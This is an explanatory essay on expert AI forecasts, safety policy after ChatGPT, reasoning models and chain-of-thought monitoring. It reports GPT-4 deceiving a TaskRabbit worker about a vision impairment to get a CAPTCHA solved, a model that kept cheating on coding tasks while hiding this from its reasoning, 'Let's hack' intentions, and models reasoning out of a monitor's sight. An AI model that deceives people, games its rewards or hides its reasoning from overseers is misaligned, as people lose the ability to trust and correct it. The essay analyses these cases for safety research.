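The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 put ChatGPT's five milestones four to ten years away. Alexander counts nine milestones that AI reached earlier than the survey's median forecast, including some it had reached before the survey. Researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of happening that soon. At least four of ChatGPT's five must be among those eight, so they were capability surprises for these researchers, each with a surprisal above 3.3 bits.

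The forecasts look even worse given that AI Impacts asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried. OpenAI did these tasks within months, so they were already feasible when the researchers answered.

Judged by its published medians, the 2016 group was also too cautious about language, though less so than the 2022 group. Three of ChatGPT's five milestones came more than three years early. Alexander nevertheless concluded that the 2016 group had been remarkably accurate. He credits it with predicting 2023 as the year AI would write a high-school history essay that would get good grades, which is when his judges thought AI managed it. But Grace and colleagues published a median of 9.6 years, which gives 2026. The difference probably comes from how they asked the question. Some researchers named the year by which a milestone would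 have a given probability, while others gave the probability for a fixed year, and the second method produces later dates.

Planned Obsolescence notes that games and robotics progressed more slowly than researchers had expected in 2016, while language and programming progressed faster. In both surveys, the milestone researchers expected soonest was AI beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which it had still not done when Alexander wrote.

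Alexander suspected that many researchers pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, their predicted dates would have stayed the same if they had held to fixed dates and moved six years later if they had always given the same number of years. The median shift was three years. In one of the strangest results, which fits his suspicion, researchers in 2022 predicted that AI would win at professional poker in 2027, although an AI program had beaten top players in 2019.

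Researchers' expectations changed much more in the year after the 2022 survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. These are the years by which each survey gave a 50 percent chance of machines outdoing people at everything:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
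| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The first date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. Surveying authors from more conferences probably did not cause the larger shift, since Grace and colleagues found that the wider sample had no notable effect on opinion. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the most likely causes, but Grace and colleagues did not ask researchers why they had changed their minds.

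The dates themselves deserve little weight. The two questions describe nearly the same event, yet the answers are about 70 years apart. In 2023, researchers asked to name a year for the first milestone put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers seem to have come to think advanced AI was closer without revising many of the detailed predictions that should have supported that view. Expectations have kept moving in the same direction, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both experts and superforecasters had again raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

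By contrast, the share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose before ChatGPT's release, from 49 percent in 2016 to 69 percent in 2022. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found 70 percent. Respondents judged priority relative to the current level, and the field had received more attention by then, so the steady share may still mean that researchers wanted more in absolute terms, but there is no sign that ChatGPT persuaded many new people.

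### Bengio and Hinton

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for the neural network research that made systems like GPT-4 possible. Neither had worked mainly on safety before 2023, and both said that year that recent progress had changed their minds.

According to TIME, Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed the winter and much of the spring to come to terms with it. Planned Obsolescence reported that in July 2023 he told a Senate hearing that he and many others had been surprised by the "giant leap" in systems like ChatGPT. The following month, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that he had expected human-level AI to take "decades to centuries" and now put it 5 to 20 years away, with 90 percent confidence. He also thought he had been wrong to pay so little attention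 to the possibility of losing control of AI.

Hinton told CBS News in March 2023 that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. In May, after leaving Google to speak freely, he told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or longer. He then wrote on Twitter that he expected it in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

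Both men were recalling their earlier views, and Hinton's remembered estimate grew by about ten years between the two interviews, though he may have had different milestones in mind. But both admitted they had been wrong about their own field, which hindsight bias makes people less likely to do, and both changed what they did. Bengio moved his research to safety, led an international scientific report on AI risks, and in 2025 founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safer kinds of AI. His shift meets the test for being caused by the jump, because the work began afterward and he gives the jump as the reason. Hinton became a public advocate for safety instead of starting a research program.

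### Alignment researchers

People who already worked on alignment were less consistently surprised. Yudkowsky said on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2023 that GPT-4 was "a bit smarter than I thought this technology was going to scale to". Leike was surprised by ChatGPT's popularity but not by its abilities, which he already knew.

Others had adjusted their expectations beforehand. In August 2022, Cotra wrote that her median date for transformative AI had moved from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because language models were improving faster than she had expected. A year earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* had described 2022 and 2023 as years of bigger language models, growing hype and venture capital. When Cotra later co-wrote Planned Obsolescence's argument that experts had been surprised, she was mostly describing other people, including academics who told her privately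 that they had not expected GPT-4's reasoning and programming.

None of these alignment researchers had recorded a forecast that gave a 10% chance or less to what ChatGPT or GPT-4 could do, so the best evidence of a capability surprise is about machine-learning researchers in general. This may be because alignment researchers had already paid more attention to GPT-3, or because so few of them wrote down forecasts that could be proved wrong.

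### The two letters

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to agree on safety rules that independent auditors could check. They also wanted governments to impose the pause if laboratories refused.

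The letter refers to the jump explicitly by using GPT-4 as its limit. Bengio, who signed it, told WNYC Studios that the "unexpected and rapid rise" of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had prompted it, and stressed that it was not a call to end all AI research. No major laboratory paused in response. Bengio later told University Affairs that companies had "kept doing what they were doing", but that opinion had changed radically among the public, decision-makers and researchers. He said some researchers had previously kept quiet for fear of being judged.

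In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement doesn't mention any model, so its wording doesn't show that the recent jump caused it, and several of the executives had expressed similar fears for years. But Hinton and Bengio had explained their own reasons for concern, and their signatures helped make the statement news.

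### Testing and the Superalignment team

GPT-3 had abilities its developers had not thought to look for. OpenAI searched for such abilities more thoroughly in GPT-4. It hired over 50 outside experts to probe the model and gave early access to a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded. The team tested whether GPT-4 could gain money and computing power, copy itself and avoid being shut down. In one exercise, the model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA after claiming to have a vision impairment.

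The team concluded that the versions it tried could not replicate on their own, but it had not tested the final model and could not train it further for the task. The team had begun this work in 2022, before ChatGPT, so GPT-4 was an early subject of independent testing for dangerous capabilities, not the reason such testing began. The testers soon had more work, though, and became a separate organization, METR, in 2023.

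In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, and set a goal of solving the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use many copies of it to work on aligning superintelligent AI.

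One of the team's experiments addressed the same difficulty as Cotra's proposal after GPT-3, that people will have to supervise models that know more than they do. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as strong as GPT-2, mistakes included. They measured how much of the difference between the two models survived:

gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model − weak teacher)

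If the teacher scores 60 percent, GPT-4 trained on correct answers scores 90, and GPT-4 trained by the teacher scores 80, then training by the teacher has recovered two-thirds of the gap between 60 and 90. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 when trained with a method that let it disagree with its teacher if it was confident. It did much worse at learning which chatbot replies people would prefer, the task most like the training OpenAI actually used.

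In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Leike and two colleagues had already set out the new team's plan to have AI do alignment research. OpenAI justified the team by the chance that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and did not cite ChatGPT or GPT-4 as a reason, so the stated link between those models and the team is weak. ChatGPT's success may have contributed to the larger budget.

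The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other teams. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

### Safety institutes and frontier safety frameworks

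In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on general-purpose AI models, citing ChatGPT as an example. At first the taskforce aimed as much to help Britain use such models as to make them safe. By November, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and the United States had announced its own institute. The institutes hired technical staff and tested models before release under voluntary agreements with companies. The British program meets the test for a shift because it began after ChatGPT's release and the government cited ChatGPT when announcing it, though the government was reacting more to ChatGPT's popularity than to any particular ability.

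Companies also began writing frontier safety frameworks, which tie a developer's safeguards to its models' measured abilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The companies presented the frameworks as preparation for more capable models, not as a reaction to GPT-4.

A framework starts with an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. The developer chooses tests that should give warning before a model fully has that ability, and repeats them as its models improve. If a model has the ability, or the developer can no longer rule that out, the developer must add specified protections before releasing it. For biological weapons, these include filters that block dangerous answers and stronger security to prevent theft of the model.

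Test timing matters because abilities can appear suddenly. Anthropic's first policy required tests at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that includes improvements in algorithms. GPT-3's skill at addition had jumped with less than a doubling in model size, so a model could go from safe to dangerous between two tests unless the developer set the warning level well below the real threshold.

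Anthropic first applied its stronger protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The company had not shown that the model could give a novice serious help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The trigger should work this way, because protections that wait for proof of danger may come too late to prevent harm.

Developers write these rules themselves and can relax them. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. Anthropic had committed to stop training more capable models if its own protections were not ready, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Governments have made the frameworks harder to abandon altogether. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

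### Overreaction or too little?

LeCun and the AI researcher Andrew Ng argued against the pause letter in April 2023, saying that a pause would hold back useful research and that superhuman AI was not close. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who had criticized large language models in 2021, objected that the letter drew attention to imagined future AI and away from the companies already harming workers and spreading false information. Machine-learning researchers were also divided. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent preferred slower progress over the next five years, 38 percent preferred faster progress, and 27 percent preferred the current speed.

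The signatories' request for time to build better tests was reasonable on the evidence available in March 2023. They wanted to limit GPT-4's successors rather than GPT-4 itself, and OpenAI could predict a model's loss but not most of its skills. Outside testers had also not seen the final version of GPT-4. The critics were right that ChatGPT's popularity was not new evidence of danger, and companies went on to release many models stronger than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. The proposal's weakness was that it offered no practical way to make competing companies stop together.

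Others make the opposite complaint, that the companies gave up little in response. The companies ignored the call for a pause, OpenAI reportedly withheld the computing power it had promised to Superalignment, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment to stop unilaterally. The companies' defenders could reply that stopping alone would have left development to less careful competitors, and that the companies accepted outside testing, published thresholds and delayed some releases until safeguards were ready.

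That reply is a better defense of the testing than of the broken promise. Testing models for dangerous abilities before release was the right goal, and within a year of ChatGPT two governments had begun building the capacity to do it. But developers already had good reason to start in 2020, after GPT-3, and OpenAI controlled its own computing budget regardless of what its competitors did.

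## Reasoning models, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to predict text and then to give answers that people liked. It trained o1 further, using reinforcement learning, to solve problems by writing a long chain of thought before answering. Language models trained this way are called reasoning models. OpenAI released an early version of o1 on September 12, 2024, and announced a stronger successor, o3, on December 20. A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model comparable to o1 that anyone could download. These were the first widely used reasoning models.

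### Training on answers that a computer can check

Minerva had also written out its steps in 2022, but it had learned to do so by imitating worked solutions. To train a reasoning model, a developer gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as a contest question with a numerical answer or a coding task with tests. The model earns a reward for a correct answer, regardless of the steps it used.

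OpenAI has published few details of its method, but DeepSeek described its own. The model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a weight,

weight = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training then makes the text of positively weighted attempts more likely and the text of negatively weighted ones less likely. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets 4 right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the problems can't be too easy or too hard.

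DeepSeek first trained a version of R1, called R1-Zero, without showing it any examples of long reasoning. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and start again when an approach failed. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added some readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly reduced accuracy.

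OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. These are percentages of problems solved in one attempt, except in the last row:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Codeforces (percentile among human programmers) | 11 | 62 | 89 |

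The gains were largest where answers are easy to check. People strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

A reasoning model becomes more accurate as it uses more computation on each question. OpenAI found that o1's AIME score rose smoothly with the logarithm of the computation used, both in training and in answering. A model can use more computation by writing a longer chain of thought or by attempting the question repeatedly. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's AIME score to 83 percent, and having a second model pick the best of 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent.

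*o1 a technical primer* argued that this removed "one of the last hard barriers to AGI", because developers could now get better decisions by using more computation when running a model. This claim went well beyond the evidence, most of which came from mathematics and programming. Other work has few problems that a program can mark, and it was unclear how far skill in these two subjects would carry over.

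### The o3 scores

AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can learn a rule it has never seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7 percent with 6 attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5 percent with 1,024.

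The jump was much larger for language models than for computer programs in general. At the rate of progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, language models would have needed another 57 years to score 75.7 percent. That rate is a poor guide to progress on the puzzles overall, because programs that searched through possible rules had reached up to 50 percent years earlier. By the time of the announcement, a combination of entries to ARC Prize's own contest could score 81 percent on a private set of puzzles.

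The higher score was also expensive. ARC Prize later estimated that each puzzle cost $26 with 6 attempts and $4,560 with 1,024, while it could pay a person about $5 to solve one. Its token counts work out to about 56,000 per attempt in both cases, so the extra money went to more attempts, not longer ones. Using 172 times as much computation cut the failure rate from 24.3 to 12.5 percent, an average gain of about 1.6 percentage points per doubling.

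OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of ARC's public training puzzles. The puzzles are meant for training, but using them makes the comparison with GPT-4o less even, and ARC Prize had no version without this training to test. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model that used less computation and was not trained directly on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that this model scored 41 percent at its low setting and 53 percent at medium. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of similar puzzles, it scored under 3 percent at both settings.

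The other famous result was on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The best earlier models solved about 2 percent of them, and OpenAI reported 25.2 percent for o3. A forum post titled *o3*, written on the day of the announcement, first described the problems as really hard. An update then explained that a quarter were at undergraduate or olympiad level, half were at graduate exam level, and only a quarter were like early research. In principle, a model could score 25 percent by solving only the easiest problems.

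The released o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for such differences. OpenAI may have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, and it may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. These explanations mean that the 25 percent score came from a model and compute budget that customers could not buy, but they don't require anyone to have cheated.

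OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, according to an Epoch AI statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. No evidence has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had to take its word for this when the score was attracting the most attention.

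In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced a revision that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. A wrong answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, so some older scores may have been too low.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gave another reason for caution. The smaller model o3-mini scored close to o3 on FrontierMath, yet the post's author could not get it to solve any recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This was good evidence that the December score meant less than people first thought, but it did not predict how much AI would improve over the next two years. In that time, AI reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard, and an Anthropic model solved 87 percent of the main FrontierMath set, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

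### The gain and the method

ARC Prize called o3's result surprising and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". But it also said the result supported its earlier position that simply making models like GPT-4 bigger would not solve the puzzles. OpenAI had indeed changed the training as well as the scale. Still, o3 was a language model that produced text one token at a time, and ARC Prize had presented such models as poor at adapting to new problems.

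The clearest dated prediction about FrontierMath came from the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in November 2024 that the problems he had seen would probably "resist AIs for several years at least". OpenAI announced o3's score of 25 percent six weeks later. However, Tao had been looking at some of the hardest problems, and o3 could have scored 25 percent without solving most of them. Since the score does not plainly contradict his prediction, neither of o3's scores clearly meets the one-in-ten rule for a capability surprise.

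The idea of using more computation for each answer was much older. In 2021 Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that ten times the computation in training could replace about fifteen times the computation during play. In 2023 Epoch AI studied similar trade-offs for several kinds of AI system, including language models, and noted that these trade-offs would matter for regulation. Noam Brown, who had built champion poker programs that planned during play, joined OpenAI that July. He wrote publicly that a general version of this planning could be worth having even if answers cost a thousand times as much, and asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug.

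Google DeepMind was pursuing the idea too. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had hinted at this work in June 2023, according to ARC Prize. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with AlphaGo-style learning as a "holy grail" for many labs. Anyone who followed these people closely had good reason to expect something like o1, but no good way to tell when it would work.

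Fewer people expected the result to be so readable. AlphaGo Zero had shown that reinforcement learning could produce superhuman decisions with no explanation a person could follow, so people could reasonably suppose that more general systems would be just as opaque. Even after o3 appeared, ARC Prize guessed that o3 searched a tree of possibilities with a separate evaluator, as DeepMind's game programs had. But *o1 a technical primer* described a simpler design, in which o1 learned to search inside a single chain of thought. The model proposed an approach, found a mistake and tried something else, mostly in ordinary English.

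In August 2022, the alignment researcher Tamera Lanham proposed "externalized reasoning oversight", in which developers would train a model to reason in text, have people or other models inspect the text, and avoid any training that would make it misleading. The plan required models' answers to depend on their written reasoning, so in 2023 Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut short or altered that reasoning to see whether the answers changed. Models relied on the reasoning heavily for some tasks and hardly at all for others, and larger models often relied on it less. By the time o1 appeared, alignment researchers therefore had reason to be cautious about trusting its reasoning.

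### Why hard tasks need written reasoning

OpenAI presented chain-of-thought monitoring as a benefit of its new models from the start. It hid o1's full chain of thought from users, partly so that it could monitor the text for signs of manipulation without training it to comply with policies or suit users' preferences. It also cited competitive advantage as a reason.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), written by 41 researchers from companies, universities, nonprofits and the British government, made the general case. It started from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes text through a fixed stack of layers, and within the network, information can only move upward from one layer to the next. To pass a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write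 it down as a token and read it again.

The number of layers in a model limits how many steps it can take in sequence without writing. A model with 100 layers can take at most roughly 100 dependent steps before it produces its next token. If it writes 10,000 tokens, each of which can build on the ones before, the limit rises to about a million. The model therefore has to write out intermediate steps in a long calculation, much as a person needs paper to multiply two long numbers.

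Korbak and colleagues argue that the most serious misbehavior, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a long-running deception, would probably need long reasoning of this kind. If the model also uses words in their normal senses, which it learned from human writing, a second AI system can read the chain of thought and flag a harmful plan before the model carries it out. Models can also think aloud when they don't need to, and researchers have found statements of intent such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. But a monitor that depends on this habit is less reliable, because the habit could fade.

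The argument has two weaknesses, both of which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. A hard task forces a model to write out some of its reasoning, but not necessarily the part that would reveal bad intent. And some harmful actions may need little reasoning at all, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important decisions. The absence of suspicious reasoning in a chain of thought is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe, though its presence is good evidence of a problem.

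They describe several ways in which monitoring could stop working:

- More reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from readable English, since only the final answer earns a reward.
- Developers could train the chain of thought directly to be short, polite or harmless, which might make it a less accurate record.
- Training on final answers could have similar effects indirectly, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the reasoning.
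- New designs could let models carry out long reasoning internally, without turning it into words.

Bowen Baker, who had led OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, had tested the second danger earlier in 2025. His team gave a model a penalty whenever its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model often still cheated but stopped mentioning it. Penalizing a worrying chain of thought, the obvious response for developers, can therefore make it useless as a warning.

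Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure how easy each model is to monitor, publish the results, and consider them in decisions about training and release. They did not ask anyone to promise to preserve readable reasoning, because some forms of direct training might make models safer overall.

### Was o1 a step backward?

In *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that GPT-4 had mostly learned human concepts by imitating people, so it tended to do roughly what it appeared to be doing. When it reasoned step by step, it interpreted its own words much as it interpreted anyone else's. He argued that reinforcement learning on answers weakens both properties. It rewards any text that leads to a correct answer, even if the text works as a private code, and it brings back the old problem that a powerful system may pursue exactly what its developers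 reward instead of what they want.

Some readers replied that a model that reasons aloud could be safer than the alternatives, provided that its reasoning is faithful, meaning that the text reflects how it actually reached its answer. Kokotajlo, the author of the 2021 scenario, ranked four designs from safest to most dangerous:

1. ordinary language models, with outside software organizing their work
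2. models trained to write long chains of thought, with measures to keep them faithful
3. the same models without such measures
4. models that reason internally without using words

Kokotajlo expected capability to increase down the list, so companies would be tempted to move in that direction. In this view, faithful reasoning would let researchers see when their attempts to instill human values had failed, though it would not itself make a model share those values. Demski agreed that preserving faithful reasoning might be the most promising direction for near-term safety research at the leading companies.

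The two sides disagreed partly because Demski compared o1 with a GPT-4 that stayed as it was, while the defenders of readable reasoning compared it with models that think without words. Competition between companies made Demski's alternative unlikely to last, so the second comparison was more useful for deciding what to do next. Demski was still right about the direction of risk. Two months after his post, R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, which showed that training on answers alone could damage readability, although DeepSeek's fix showed that the damage was easy to limit at that stage.

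### Measuring whether monitoring works

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported the first large set of tests, with 13 evaluations in 24 simulated environments. In some, researchers changed one thing in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the change had affected the answer. In others, the model solved problems with only a few possible solution methods, and the monitor had to identify which one it had used. In a third group, the monitor had to predict something researchers could verify, such as whether the model had cheated on a programming task.

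A good monitor has to catch misbehavior without raising constant false alarms. One score in OpenAI's results combines the two:

score = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 20 percent of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

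In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. More reinforcement learning did not noticeably harm monitoring in the two training runs OpenAI examined. Demski's argument would have suggested a worse result, but two runs are a small sample.

OpenAI also found that a small model that thinks for a long time can perform about as well as a large model that thinks briefly, while being easier to monitor. The small model costs more to run in this case, so companies might have to choose between lower costs and easier monitoring. OpenAI called the extra cost a "monitorability tax". In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control their reasoning text when asked, which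 made deliberate concealment harder.

The outlook worsened that September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI said that this was unintentional and that Astra did not do its thinking in a hidden layer. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) describes an AISI test in which Astra solved problems without writing any steps that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had only managed problems that would take about 6 minutes.

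That result does not refute the argument from the transformer's layers, which holds that sufficiently long reasoning must appear in text, but it means that the threshold for "sufficiently long" can rise, and more tasks now fall below it. By late 2026, the greater danger was therefore that models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Demski had worried more about a private language, but either change leaves less reasoning that a monitor can read.

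By December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) had found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. At OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion. AISI had warned of such changes in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might erode. Better text prediction and some design changes help models reason without writing their reasoning down, while reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can give them more control over what they write. Measures of these two abilities are imperfect stand-ins for how well monitoring works in practice.

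An extra training stage may slow the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, proposed rewarding a chain of thought for being informative about the model's eventual answer. This avoids the problem in Baker's experiment, which rewarded text for looking innocent to a particular monitor. The method improved monitoring in all three of the test models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately degraded. That result does not establish whether it works on the largest commercial models.

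### Rules based on training compute

Reasoning models also caused trouble for governments that chose which models to oversee based on training compute, the total computation used to make a model. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

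These rules treat training compute as a rough measure of ability, and R1 showed how rough it had become. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. DeepSeek's base model for R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so

training compute ≈ 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a third of the European threshold, and the reinforcement learning added comparatively little. Yet R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, above the result OpenAI published for o1 in September.

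A threshold on training compute also doesn't account for how much computation people will use when they run the model. The o3 preview failed half as often with 1,024 attempts as with 6, with no change to the model itself. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in early 2025 that this could undermine rules based on training compute. He added that a company could use large amounts of computation to generate answers internally, then train its next model on them, a process much like Christiano's iterated amplification.

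Lawmakers have addressed only part of this problem. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward its compute threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the EU threshold. Neither threshold counts the compute used to answer users' questions. Training compute is still a sensible first filter, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists and it spares small companies needless paperwork, but it is no longer good enough as the main test of danger. Frontier safety frameworks work better because they rely on measured abilities, provided that testers give a model as much time and as many attempts as a determined user would.

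### Stronger research than commitments

Chain-of-thought monitoring meets the test for a shift in a safety agenda. The idea predates o1, but work on it grew across companies and institutes afterward. Korbak and colleagues attribute the opportunity for this monitoring to reasoning models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites work from that year by the testing organization METR, the nonprofit Redwood Research and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

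The research response was well aimed and took few resources. It used a feature of the new models to watch for the dangers that their training created, and it produced measurements that later showed the feature's decline. But it could have come sooner, since OpenAI had described the opportunity in September 2024. Its large set of evaluations took another fifteen months, which left less than a year of results before Astra.

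The response was much weaker where it might have conflicted with a company's interests. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider monitorability when deciding whether to release a model, but a developer can consider it and still release a model that is hard to monitor. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper. The kind of reporting that paper recommended now goes to the EU's AI Office under a code of practice, which at least gives a regulator the information. The legal scholar Christoph Winter went further in *Suspicious Minds* (2026), arguing that gains in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI.

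OpenAI's own work had shown that companies can sometimes make monitoring easier by running a smaller model for longer. A proportionate rule would have required a developer to do this instead of releasing a model that is harder to monitor, unless it could show that another safeguard worked as well. An absolute ban on such models would be hard to justify, since monitoring is imperfect and another safeguard might replace it.

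## From an olympiad gold medal to Millennium Prize problems, 2025 to 2026

The first reasoning models learned mostly from problems whose answers a program could check. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students, asks for proofs, which people have to check. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Graders mark each proof from 0 to 7, and a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Two prominent alignment researchers had estimated the probability of that result more than three years earlier.

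### The forecast

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano, who disagreed about how smoothly AI would advance, looked for predictions on which they differed and that could be tested reasonably soon. One of the few they found concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms. An AI system built before the contest began had to win gold within its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Christiano also gave less than a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. He thought bronze or silver more likely, at perhaps 20 percent, and said that neither would change his views.

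Christiano at first thought 2025 was too early for an AI to win gold. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Four solved problems are sometimes enough for gold, and some types of problem, such as geometry, suit machines. He later explained in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had mainly worried that a traditional theorem-proving program would win gold in a year with a low threshold.

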